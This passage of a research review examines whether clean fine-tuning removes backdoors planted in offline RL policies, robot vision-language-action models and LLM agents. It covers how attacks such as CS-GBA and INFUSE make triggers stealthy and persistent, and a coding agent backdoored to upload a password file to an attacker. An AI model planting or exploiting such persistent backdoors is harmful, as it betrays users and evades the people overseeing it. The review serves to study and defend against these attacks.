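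Another of their experiments makes it plausible that the output changes gradually during fine-tuning. They randomly changed each of the trigger's values by up to 10 percent. The success rate stayed at 100 percent on Half-Cheetah but fell from 98 to 78 percent on Walker2d. Dai and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to the smoothness of these models, in which small changes to the input produce small changes in the output. Small changes to the weights should usually also produce small changes in the output. Fine-tuning would then move the triggered output gradually away from the target, and the success rate could drop sharply when the output moved outside the tolerance.

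*Why attack success rate gives a false picture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem with language models. It argues that a low attack success rate shows only that a model has stopped producing one specific output, not that it has started producing useful ones. For a robot policy, the useful output is the action it would have taken without the trigger.

Whether the residual effect matters depends on the task. A car that turns the wheel 85 percent as far as the attacker wanted may still leave the road, while a walking robot that briefly comes close to the attacker's target action might only stumble. Measuring returns could settle this, but Dai and colleagues did so only for policies they had not fine-tuned. With the trigger at every twentieth step, relative performance fell from 0.87 to 0.27. Holding the trigger for 10 consecutive steps lowered it to 0.02, but holding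 it for 5 steps lowered it only to 0.77. Running the same trigger schedules on the fine-tuned policy would show how much of this harm the residual effect still causes.

Testing with the original trigger may also understate what an attacker could do after the repair, because the attacker optimized the trigger's values for the weights before fine-tuning. In one comparison on Half-Cheetah, optimized values gave a success rate of 56 percent, while four sets of unoptimized values gave zero. If an attacker could obtain the fine-tuned policy, optimizing the trigger again might bring the output back within the tolerance. This is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because the residual effect would already leave the output close to the tolerance.

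### How the two experiments compare

Dai and colleagues followed BAFFLE's choice of robot datasets, so both experiments used Half-Cheetah recordings from a moderately good policy. Fine-tuning in both ran for a tenth as many updates as the original training, but almost everything else differed.

| | BAFFLE | TrojanTO |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker plants the backdoor | Before training, in the dataset | After training, in the finished policy |
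| Poisoned data | 10% of the dataset | 10 trajectories |
| Type of learner | Behavior cloning and eight critic-based algorithms | Sequence models |
| Trigger | Three sensor readings at their median values | Three sensor readings at optimized values |
| Goal of the attack | A low return | One exact action |
| Measure of repair | Change in triggered return | Attack success rate |
| Trigger schedule in the test | One step in every 20 | One step per episode |
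| Clean transitions for fine-tuning | About 100,000 | About 10,000 |
| Fine-tuning updates | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Result on Half-Cheetah | About 29% of the gap closed | Success rate of 4% |

The two percentages in the last row measure different things, so a success rate of 4 percent does not mean that fine-tuning undid 96 percent of the damage.

The contrast is also less general than it looks because of the choice of robot. Fine-tuning repaired most of BAFFLE's damage on Half-Cheetah but closed at most 8 percent of the gap on Hopper, Walker2d and Carla-Lane. Half-Cheetah is also the only task on which Dai and colleagues report near-complete removal. Hopper would have been a harder test, and the attack can plant a strong backdoor there. With a target of 1 on every joint, it succeeded every time in all three sequence models.

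### Which differences could explain the results?

The amount of clean data does not explain why fine-tuning looked more successful against TrojanTO. Dai and colleagues used about a tenth as many clean transitions and a fifth as many updates as Gong and colleagues, so if more clean data always meant more removal, their fine-tuning should have been less successful. More data might still have helped in either experiment, since the two also differed in other ways.

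But the number of clean transitions doesn't show how often the policy trained on each one. Dai and colleagues' standard training settings use batches of 64 sequences, each 20 steps long. If fine-tuning kept those settings, each update covered up to 1,280 transitions, and 10,000 updates used each of the 10,000 clean transitions about 1,280 times. With a batch of 256 single transitions, a common size for critic-based methods, BAFFLE's 50,000 updates would have used each clean transition about 128 times. Heavy repetition could move the weights further from their backdoored values, but it could also overfit the policy to a few trajectories. The experiments give no way to measure either effect.

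A weak initial backdoor doesn't convincingly explain why fine-tuning removed TrojanTO either. Dai and colleagues compared how TrojanTO, their own attack, and BAFFLE's attack affected the returns of sequence models. With the trigger at every twentieth step, BAFFLE lowered relative performance from 0.75 to 0.56, a loss of about a quarter, while TrojanTO caused a loss of more than two thirds. A backdoor that does great damage can still be easy to remove.

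Timing is a more plausible reason. A policy trained on BAFFLE's dataset learns its normal behavior and its backdoor together throughout training. TrojanTO uses only ten trajectories to add a backdoor to a policy that already works, so the backdoor is the last thing the policy learns before the user fine-tunes it. A backdoor added this late might depend on small weight changes that further training easily disturbs. The comparison can't confirm this, because the policies also differed in type. Those with early backdoors in the BAFFLE test were all behavior-cloned or critic-based, and those with late backdoors were all sequence models.

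The type of learner could therefore explain the same difference. A sequence model learns by matching recorded actions, so fine-tuning trains its output directly. In most of BAFFLE's algorithms, a critic also influences the policy, and it may keep assigning high values to the attacker's actions. BAFFLE's nine algorithms include behavior cloning, which has no critic and is the most similar to a sequence model. If fine-tuning had repaired the behavior-cloned policy much better than the others, that would have suggested the critic was the cause, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

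Researchers could separate the effect of timing from that of the learner by planting a backdoor in a sequence model through its training data. Dai and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is possible but unreliable. When they used BAFFLE's method with a target of 1 on every joint, the success rate was 100 percent in one Half-Cheetah experiment. In another, it was only 9 percent with 10 percent of the trajectories poisoned, and it never exceeded 30 percent at higher poisoning rates. Researchers could fine-tune a policy from the successful experiment and compare it with a fine-tuned policy containing TrojanTO's backdoor. The two would share a learner and a measure but differ in how the attacker planted the backdoor.

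The effects of the attack's goal and the measure of repair are harder to separate, because each measure is suited to its own attack. If fine-tuning slightly changes the policy's output when the trigger is present, BAFFLE's attacker will often still get a bad action, while TrojanTO's attacker may miss the target action.

In the hypothetical case A above, the attack success rate falls to zero while the triggered action remains almost as abnormal as before. If that action was harmful, the return might recover only slightly. Two groups of researchers could therefore measure this policy correctly and disagree about whether the backdoor was removed, if one used the attack success rate and the other used the return.

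The measure is the only explanation with direct evidence behind it, because Dai and colleagues observed the residual effect themselves. Part of the apparent disagreement very likely comes from the tolerance, but how much is unclear without the distance between triggered and normal outputs, or the triggered return, before and after fine-tuning. Timing and type of learner could still matter a great deal, and we can't tell from the two experiments which of them matters more.

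### Have later attacks settled the question?

A crudely planted backdoor can also be suppressed before training has finished, because conservative algorithms such as CQL lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. CS-GBA, the January 2026 attack by Zhao and colleagues, is designed to get past this protection while poisoning only 5 percent of the dataset.

They first train a critic on the clean data and look for the transitions that it predicts worst. The error for each one is

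> error = | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |,

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. They poison the transitions with the largest errors, on the reasoning that these influence the critic most. For the trigger, they pick a sensor reading that normally varies together with others and set it to its 95th percentile. The reading is plausible by itself but doesn't fit the rest of the state. To find a bad action, they start from the recorded one and take a few small steps in the direction that lowers its estimated value, so the result still resembles the recorded actions. A high reward completes the false record.

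Zhao and colleagues' experiments have three stated aims: to show that the attack works on a small budget, to show that it gets past the algorithms' conservatism, and to measure what each component contributes. None of these aims involves testing whether clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor. The defenses they describe penetrating are the conservatism built into the original training, so their success against those defenses is little evidence of what further training on clean data would do.

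The trigger's design may still affect how well such a repair works. About 5 percent of clean records have the chosen reading at or above the trigger's value, so fine-tuning on clean data would include some states that partly resemble triggered ones. This might weaken the backdoor, or it might do very little, since the policy could have learned to respond to the mismatch between readings, which clean records rarely show.

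Something similar could happen in driving. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, a 2025 paper that attacks five offline driving agents, uses the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. The attacker describes the required maneuvers in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events, and a model of driver behavior generates matching trajectories. Ordinary traffic recordings will never contain a white patch in the corner of the camera image, but if they cover enough traffic, they could include maneuvers very close to this trigger, along with examples of the right response.

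The poisoning method in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (November 2025) could be used to test the rival explanations. As in BAFFLE, the attacker plants the backdoor before training, but the policy learns without a critic by copying recorded actions, much as a sequence model does. If clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor, planting it before training would not be enough to make it survive. If the backdoor remained, a critic would not be necessary for survival.

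## Why can training on clean data leave the triggered behavior in place?

Clean recordings never show the trigger, so training on them does not directly penalize the triggered behavior. It can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the policy uses both with and without the trigger. The simplest case is a policy in which one weight responds only to the trigger.

### A linear policy

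Suppose a policy computes a single action from its ordinary sensor readings x and one extra input z, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

> action = w·x + v·z.

The weights w produce the normal behavior. The weight v is the backdoor, since the trigger shifts the action by v in every state. If behavior cloning minimizes half the squared difference between this action and the recorded action a, the gradients for one record are

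> gradient on w = (action − a) · x
>
> gradient on v = (action − a) · z.

In clean data z is always 0, so the gradient on v is zero for every record, and no amount of clean data changes v. Fine-tuning may change w, for instance to suit a different robot. This also changes the triggered action, which includes w·x, but the trigger still shifts the action by v.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result. If an attacker poisons a linear model along a direction that clean data never use, the best model for the poisoned data and the best model for the clean data give identical outputs on all clean inputs, so a loss calculated on those inputs is the same for both.

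The one force that does act on v is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With plain gradient steps, each step multiplies v by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay. For a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.01 and 50,000 steps, the number in BAFFLE's fine-tuning test, that gives

> (1 − 0.0003 × 0.01)^50,000 ≈ 0.86.

The backdoor keeps about 86 percent of its original size. Halving it would take about 231,000 steps, and reducing it to 5 percent would take about a million, twice the length of BAFFLE's original training.

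This figure depends on the optimizer. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. If the decay enters the loss as a penalty, the penalty is the only gradient v has, and Adam enlarges it until v moves by about the learning rate at each step. A v of 1 would then shrink to about zero within about 10,000 steps. AdamW applies the decay separately and gives the slow result above. This difference probably matters less in a real network, where few weights respond only to the trigger.

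*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proved that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. The theorem doesn't apply to the linear example because the clean loss is flat along v. Adding weight decay makes the loss curve upward along v, and v then shrinks toward zero. But the theorem also assumes a learning rate inversely proportional to the curvature, and for a decay of 0.01 the first step would need a learning rate of 100.

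### From one weight to a network

In a neural network, nearly all weights affect the output in many states, so training on clean states also changes the output in triggered ones. A first-order approximation gives the size of this side effect. Let f(s) be the network's action in state s, and let eᵢ = f(sᵢ) − aᵢ be its current error on clean record i. One small gradient step on n clean records changes the action in a triggered state s̃ by about

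> change at s̃ ≈ −(learning rate / n) · Σᵢ K(s̃, sᵢ) · eᵢ.

K(s̃, sᵢ) is the dot product of the gradients of f(s̃) and f(sᵢ) with respect to the weights. It measures similarity and is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Each clean record contributes its similarity to the triggered state times the current error on that record, so it has no effect if either is zero. Peinemann and colleagues give the version for infinitesimally small steps, in which K is the neural tangent kernel.

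A change in the triggered action isn't yet a repair, because the normal action in the same state may move with it. Subtracting one change from the other gives the effect on the gap between them:

> change in gap ≈ −(learning rate / n) · Σᵢ [K(s̃, sᵢ) − K(s, sᵢ)] · eᵢ,

where s is the same state without the trigger. In the linear policy the two similarities are equal and the bracket is zero. In a network, a clean record narrows or widens the gap only to the extent that it affects the triggered and normal actions differently.

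The errors are small to begin with in a policy that performs well on clean data. They aren't zero on every record, because recorded actions are noisy and the policy learns something like their average. But once training on clean data has converged, the errors cancel when weighted by the gradients:

> Σᵢ eᵢ · (gradient of f(sᵢ)) = 0.

The sum in the first formula is then zero for every state, even triggered states that closely resemble the clean data. Random batches still change the weights, but these changes don't tend to restore the normal action. BAFFLE's fine-tuning must have begun fairly near this point, since the clean records came from the same source as 90 percent of the original training data.

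In image classifiers, fine-tuning on clean data can quickly correct most of the errors caused by inserting a backdoor, without removing the backdoor itself. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the attacker writes a backdoor directly into a network's last layers, which slightly lowers its accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning those layers on about 500 clean images raised one network's accuracy from 74.1 to 79.1 percent in a single pass, close to the original 80.2. The attack success rate stayed above 99 percent through all 20 passes. Results differed for other combinations of network and dataset, and in one the success rate fell to about 3 percent, so fast recovery on clean images doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives.

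The evidence from language models is more ambiguous. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoored model for judging movie reviews that was trained further on programming and mathematics problems. Attack success fell to 67 percent, and accuracy on reviews fell to 81 percent. When the new training also included clean reviews, accuracy rose to about 88 percent and attack success returned to 100 percent. We would expect this if the unfamiliar tasks produced large errors that moved shared weights, while the reviews held those weights in place. However, the attacker had chosen the trigger so that clean training would reinforce the backdoor, so the reviews may have strengthened the backdoor rather than just held the weights in place.

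### What happens to the critic?

Most offline algorithms also train a critic, and clean transitions can't directly correct the inflated value the critic learned for the bad action in triggered states. The update compares Q(s, a) with r + γ·Q(s′, a′), and neither s nor s′ contains the trigger, so the inflated value appears on neither side. If the critic were a table with one entry per state and action, the inflated entry would never change. An offline learner also can't discover the mistake by trying the action.

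In a network, the value can still drift by the same similarity-times-error rule, but the errors may not die away as they do in behavior cloning. Wang and colleagues, who study backdoors activated by deleting data, point out that the critic's target for a given transition keeps moving because it depends on a network that is itself changing. Clean fine-tuning may therefore disturb a critic's shared weights for longer. Whether this would weaken a backdoor is an open question.

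The inflated value may also matter less after poisoning than it appears to. Clean fine-tuning adjusts the policy using the critic's values in clean states only, and in many methods the policy network acts without the critic at deployment. The inflated value helped create the backdoor, but the policy's own weights now hold it, and correcting the critic wouldn't repair them unless training also visited triggered states.

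The details differ between algorithms:

- Behavior cloning has no critic, and the formulas for the policy apply as they stand. Its backdoor should be the easiest to analyze, though not necessarily the easiest to remove.

- In TD3+BC, the critic's term and the behavior-cloning term both favored the bad action in triggered states during poisoned training. In clean fine-tuning, both operate only in clean states, so the behavior-cloning term never pulls the triggered action back to normal.

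- CQL pushes down the values of unrecorded actions, but in the poisoned records the bad action is the recorded one. Its conservatism therefore protected that action and pushed down the value of the normal one. At a triggered state, the same penalty could now lower the bad action's value, because no clean record contains that action with the trigger. But the algorithm applies the penalty only in states from the dataset.

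- IQL imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rates above the state's estimated value. The inflated rewards probably gave the poisoned records extra weight during the original training. With those records gone, fine-tuning is behavior cloning with unequal weights. The critic can change how much each clean record counts, but it cannot supply a missing record of the right action under the trigger.

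BCQ is an exception because its policy doesn't act alone at deployment. It generates several candidate actions, and its critic selects the action with the highest estimated value. Even if clean fine-tuning made the generator produce some normal actions in triggered states, the critic could still select a bad one.

These conclusions follow from the algorithms' training objectives. Testing them would require measuring the critic's values in triggered states before and after fine-tuning, but the experiments on offline policies measured returns and attack success instead.

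One experiment bears on the central claim that records of triggered states matter in a way that ordinary clean records do not. Wang and colleagues supplemented their poisoned trajectories with others that paired the same trigger with the original, correct actions. They retrained the policy after deleting either these corrective trajectories or an equal number of clean ones. The numbers below are the points of return the policy lost because of the trigger.

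| Robot and algorithm | Nothing deleted | Clean trajectories deleted | Corrective trajectories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

Deleting the corrective trajectories increased the damage in every case, though only modestly for IQL on Hopper. Deleting clean ones had a small and inconsistent effect. The comparison is weaker evidence about how useful more clean data would be, because each deletion removed at most about a tenth of the dataset and left plenty of clean trajectories. The policies were also retrained from scratch, without the old policy's weights.

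### Do separate features protect a backdoor?

Researchers have looked in image classifiers for parts of the network that backdoors rely on but clean inputs hardly use. The results don't support the simple rule suggested by the similarity formula, that a backdoor should survive best when it relies on such parts.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, identified the internal channels that contributed most to the attacker's chosen class on triggered images. They then measured how much those channels contributed on 20,000 clean images and ranked them against ordinary channels. A low percentile means the channels contribute little on clean images. In a separate test, they fine-tuned each classifier on 1 percent of the clean data.

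| Attack | Trigger | Percentile of backdoor channels on clean images | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 0.6 | 0.0% |
| Refool | A faint reflection | 9.9 | 92.3% |
| BadNets | A small patch | 19.6 | 0.7% |
| Blend | A pattern mixed into the whole image | 21.2 | 99.9% |

All four attacks succeeded at least 97 percent of the time before fine-tuning. WaNet's backdoor was the most separate, but fine-tuning removed it completely. Blend's channels were the most active on clean images, and fine-tuning left its backdoor intact.

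Fine-pruning is a second test of the idea that backdoors are in dormant neurons. It removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest, so it should reliably remove backdoors if the idea is correct. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), fine-pruning left the Blend attack's success rate at 99.99 percent and BadNets' at 71.7 percent, while WaNet's fell to 4.6 percent. Using a larger network and a different dataset, Lee and colleagues also found that Blend survived fine-pruning and WaNet did not.

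Earlier work had suggested the opposite. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) plotted the features that a classifier computes just before its final layer. The triggered images had formed a separate cluster when fine-tuning removed the backdoor, but were mixed with clean images of the attacker's chosen class when it failed.

Training on clean examples that share features with triggered inputs weakens a backdoor if those examples call for a different output from the attacker's. In Min and colleagues' failed cases, the triggered images shared features with clean images that belonged to the attacker's class. Training on those images would preserve the link between the shared features and that class, which may explain why the backdoor survived. A policy could have the same problem if the attacker's bad action is a good one in other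 states and the network represents those states and the triggered ones alike. Nobody seems to have tested this in offline reinforcement learning.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ask what kind of further training would remove a backdoor completely. They treat removal as forgetting, and a model forgets an old task most when the new task resembles it. The new task should therefore align with the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean one, so that training overwrites the backdoor without affecting the clean task. Clean fine-tuning does nearly the opposite, because it repeats the clean task.

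### How far do the weights move?

When a model makes only small errors on clean data, fine-tuning may leave its weights too close to where they started to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned models on all the available clean images, to rule out a shortage of data. For most attacks, though not for BadNets, the loss on triggered images measured against the attacker's label stayed low, meaning the models still tended to predict that label. The paper proposes pushing the weights further from their starting point.

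Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analyzed the size of the movement in language models. LoRA is an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable update. For a linear classifier, they prove that the correct answer wins on a triggered input if the update is scaled up by more than

> (backdoor strength / net alignment) × (size of original weights / size of update),

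where net alignment is how strongly the update favors the correct answer on clean inputs, minus how much the trigger can disturb that effect. Below this threshold, the proof guarantees nothing either way. In the models they measured, the update was much smaller than the original weights in every layer, so the threshold was high. One reason is that the models had little left to learn. A model poisoned while learning from one set of reviews already classified 86 percent of another set correctly before any fine-tuning.

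Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and, as Luong and Chen note, generally causes more forgetting. Its effect still depends on how far the weights move. In Lee and colleagues' tests, attack success fell below 22 percent in the three of eight cases where fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy most, by 11 to 24 percentage points. Where clean accuracy fell less, the backdoor often survived, although WaNet's did not. Lost accuracy is only an indirect sign of weight movement, but the pattern suggests that fine-tuning removed some of these backdoors by damaging the network generally.

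Their distillation experiments clarify the role of the starting weights. A new network trained to imitate the backdoored network's outputs on clean images did not inherit the Blend backdoor, and the attack succeeded only 0.1 percent of the time. When the backdoored network itself was fine-tuned on clean images, the attack still succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. Training on clean images did not change whether a network had the trigger rule.

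Evidence that poisoning changed certain weights is weak evidence that the backdoor is stored there. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from the marks poisoned training leaves in a language model's weights, but restoring scanned weights to their original values left attack success at 0.97. In another model, the marks still revealed the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working. Caution is also warranted with *ATAAT* (2026), an attack on robot policies that supposedly relies on parameters clean training hardly updates, because the paper asserts this mechanism without measuring it.

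### Why would less poison make a backdoor harder to remove?

Min and colleagues found that how well fine-tuning worked depended largely on the poisoning rate. When at least 10 percent of the training images were poisoned, fine-tuning was effective against the three attacks they tested at those rates. When 0.5 or 1 percent were poisoned, it lowered average attack success only from 89.9 to 74.4 percent, and BadNets at 1 percent still succeeded almost 100 percent of the time.

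A calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that training on a dataset with poisoning rate p has converged. The clean and poisoned records then pull the weights in exactly opposite directions:

> clean gradient = −(p / (1 − p)) × backdoor gradient.

Once the poisoned records are gone, the backdoor gradient no longer balances the clean gradient, and the first fine-tuning step weakens the backdoor. The clean gradient is one ninth the size of the backdoor gradient at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, and one ninety-ninth at 1 percent. If the backdoor gradients are similar at the two rates, the first step weakens the backdoor much less at the lower rate. They may differ, because a network trained on fewer poisoned records may fit them less well. If the network fits both the clean and the poisoned records perfectly, both gradients are zero and the first step doesn't weaken the backdoor, whatever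 the poisoning rate.

Clean data can also make the backdoor more precise when it is first learned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to produce a backdoor alone but produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples leave it unclear which feature should lead to the bad behavior. The clean ones share every feature except the trigger, so the model can learn that the trigger is the one that matters. By this reasoning, the clean 90 percent of a poisoned robot dataset helps tie the bad action to the trigger, and fine-tuning on more such data repeats a distinction the policy has already learned.

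The classifier results don't transfer directly to offline policies. Min and colleagues could remove backdoors from classifiers by fine-tuning when the poisoning rate was 10 percent, but BAFFLE's backdoor largely survived fine-tuning at the same rate.

### When clean data and the trigger overlap

The linear policy is an extreme case because its trigger has its own input. Real triggers often consist of ordinary values. For example, Gong and colleagues set three velocity readings to their medians, so many clean states have readings near at least one of the trigger's values. Because of this and the shared weights, the overlap is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so some forgetting should occur.

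Overlap also makes the backdoor harder to plant. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the maximum response that poisoning can produce shrinks as the clean data vary more along the trigger's direction. BAFFLE's policies had already trained on clean records of this kind, so fine-tuning has to remove a backdoor that formed despite them. Removing the poisoned records upsets the balance described above, so the backdoor should weaken only until the policy settles into a new balance.

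The results from policies are broadly compatible with this account. BAFFLE's backdoor weakened noticeably on only one task, and the partial forgetting reported in *BACKDOORL* leveled off. The near-complete removal of TrojanTO's backdoor also fits if the late, brief poisoning never reached a stable balance with the clean data. But the account doesn't predict how much forgetting each case should show, so these results are a weak test of it.

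A stronger test comes from language-model agents, for which Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the gradients themselves. The agents fix software, and a certain comment in the code makes them upload a file of passwords to the attacker. To first order, one clean step changes the loss on the backdoor by

> change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient).

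A negative dot product means the clean step raises this loss and weakens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues divided the product by the length of the backdoor gradient and got a negative value for each of three models, as the balance argument suggests.

| Model size (parameters) | Normalized dot product before fine-tuning | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 100% | 8% |
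| 7 billion | −0.079 | 100% | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 100% | 7% |

The errors were also large enough to leave plenty to learn. In the largest model, the loss on clean data fell from about 0.22 at the start of fine-tuning to below 0.03 at the end. Both factors in the formula were present, and most of the backdoor disappeared. The model with the least negative value also had the highest backdoor survival, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor to begin with.

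Another of their experiments shows a limit of the first-order account. They built variants of a backdoored model whose normalized dot product was so close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008) that the first clean step should hardly have affected any of them. After the full fine-tuning, attack success ranged from 23 percent for the variants with the weakest backdoors to 95 percent for those with the strongest. Gradients change over thousands of steps, and a backdoor that starts with a larger margin can lose more of it before the output changes. A small initial overlap is therefore not enough for a weak backdoor to survive.

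## Does the same hold for robot and language agents trained by imitation?

Many large robot and language agents learn by copying recorded demonstrations, much as a behavior-cloned policy does. People who download these agents routinely fine-tune them on their own clean data, and several groups have tested how this affects backdoors. Fine-tuning usually weakens ordinary backdoors considerably but seldom removes them completely. Some backdoors designed to persist remain almost intact, even though these agents have no critic that could preserve them.

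The agents are also far larger than the policies in the BAFFLE and TrojanTO experiments. OpenVLA, a widely used robot model, has 7 billion parameters, while a policy for a simulated robot such as Half-Cheetah usually has well under a million.

### Robot models

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements. Its developers trained it on 970,000 recorded demonstrations, and users then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they want their own robot to do.

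Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, poisoned models of this kind before release and then fine-tuned them on clean demonstrations, as a user would. The trigger was an ordinary object in the scene, such as a blue mug. Their attack, INFUSE, confines the backdoor to parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes. For comparison, they put an earlier attack, from *BadVLA* (2025), through the same test. They scored both with

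> attack success = (1 − T / T₀) × (C / C₀),

capped at 100 percent. T and C are the poisoned model's rates of task success with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for a model that nobody poisoned.

| Test after clean fine-tuning | Model | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated tasks) | OpenVLA | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO (simulated tasks) | π0.5 | 85.9% | 45.2% |
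| SimplerEnv (simulated tasks) | SpatialVLA | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Real robot arm | OpenVLA | 79.8% | 36.6% |

When the trigger was absent, fine-tuned OpenVLA models with INFUSE's backdoor completed 95.0 percent of the LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.4 percent for unpoisoned models. A user who tested the robot under normal conditions would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

The clean data for LIBERO came from four sets of ten tasks each. *ATAAT*, which uses the same four sets, reports that each task usually has 29 to 50 demonstrations, so a full set holds roughly 300 to 500. Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of training steps in their main text, so it is hard to tell whether more training would have weakened BadVLA's backdoor further.

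The score also counts general damage as attack success. One poisoned model completed 76.0 percent of its tasks without the trigger and 77.5 percent with it. The trigger did not reduce its success, but the formula still gives an attack success of 15.3 percent because the model had become worse at everything. Measuring only the drop caused by the trigger excludes this damage. Averaged over the four LIBERO sets, that drop is about 97 percent for INFUSE and 28 percent for BadVLA, so the contrast between the two attacks remains.

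The real-robot results need more caution because even unpoisoned models completed only 29.3 percent of the tasks. INFUSE's models completed 28.3 percent without the trigger and about 5 percent with it, so the score of 79.8 percent reflects a large relative drop from a low success rate.

### Where the backdoor sits

Zhou and colleagues' most informative experiment compares three versions of their attack, which differ in the parts of the model that the poisoned training could change. After clean fine-tuning, attack success averaged 95.3 percent when the backdoor was in the parts that fine-tuning changes least, 42.2 percent when it was spread over the whole model, and 10.8 percent when it was in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. Part of that 10.8 percent comes from the general damage described above, so that third backdoor had almost disappeared.

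The robot experiments suggest that a backdoor's survival depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, which fits the analysis of weight movement in classifiers and language models. A part of a model can be essential to normal behavior and still change very little during fine-tuning, because it already works well enough for the new task. The robot results therefore need not conflict with those from image classifiers, where backdoors did not survive best in parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use.

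Fine-tuning had some effect even on INFUSE's backdoor. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's arm with the trigger present, fine-tuning had moved it part of the way back toward the normal path. The robot still failed at its task, so this correction hardly showed in the success rate.

*ATAAT* argues that a backdoor in parameters that normal tasks hardly use would also survive clean fine-tuning, but doesn't test this. Its experiments measure attack success before any clean fine-tuning (72.5 and 74.8 percent on two LIBERO sets), resistance to several other defenses, and how the clean and backdoor gradients relate while the attacker plants the backdoor. The argument also has a gap, because a new task may use parameters that the old tasks hardly used.

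Backdoors outside the stable parts of a model can also fade slowly. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes one that shared its weights with normal behavior and still succeeded 73.4 percent of the time after 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, down from 86.4 percent.

### Why do two tests of BadVLA disagree?

*BadVLA* itself reports that its backdoor survives fine-tuning. After models with a backdoor planted on one LIBERO set were fine-tuned on the others, attack success averaged between 90.6 and 97.9 percent, well above the 31.7 percent that Zhou and colleagues measured.

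The published averages include the set on which the attacker planted the backdoor, where there was nothing new to learn. Excluding that set barely changes the averages, which then range from 87.5 to 97.7 percent. The individual scores imply that the models almost never completed a task with the trigger present. Even the lowest score, 71.2 percent, comes from a model that had learned only 70 percent of its new tasks and failed at all of them when the trigger was present.

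Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to BadVLA's assumption that the attacker can influence how the user fine-tunes the model. This is plausible because BadVLA plants the backdoor in one part of the model, then holds that part fixed while training the rest on clean data. If the later fine-tuning also held that part fixed, it could not have altered the backdoor, but fine-tuning the whole model could. Both measurements would then be correct, and both would support the conclusion that the backdoor is in the part where BadVLA planted it.

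BadVLA's experiment also differs from the tests on offline policies because it fine-tuned the models on tasks they could not yet do. In BAFFLE's test, the clean data came from a task that the policy had already learned. BadVLA's poisoned models completed none of the new tasks before fine-tuning, with or without the trigger, so there was no gap between clean and triggered performance to close. After fine-tuning, the models could do the new tasks, but the old backdoor still disrupted their performance when the trigger was present.

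### Language agents

Zhan and colleagues' software-fixing agents are a closer match to an offline policy than most language models are, because they learn from recorded trajectories and act over many steps. Clean fine-tuning used 5,000 recorded trajectories in which an agent had solved its task. The 3,000 updates took eight trajectories at a time, which makes nearly five passes through the data. As already described, this left attack success at 8, 20 and 7 percent in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, all from the Qwen family. (Zhan and colleagues went on to train the agents by live reinforcement learning, which is a different procedure.)

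These rates depend on when the trigger appears during the agent's task. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model carried out the attack in 20 percent of tests when the trigger appeared at a random point, as in all the figures above, but in 2 percent when it appeared at the earliest possible point. Someone who tested only the earliest point might conclude that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

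More training on the same data helped very little. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success from 20 to 17 percent, and up to 800 more left it at 16. New data helped much more. When Zhan and colleagues took the model at 17 percent and trained it for 3,100 updates on 4,871 trajectories it had not seen, attack success fell to 2 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the new trajectories were failed attempts at their tasks and training on them ran for longer. But the plateau on the old data resembles the one in the two-player games of *BACKDOORL*, and is what we would expect if the model had little left to learn from the old trajectories.

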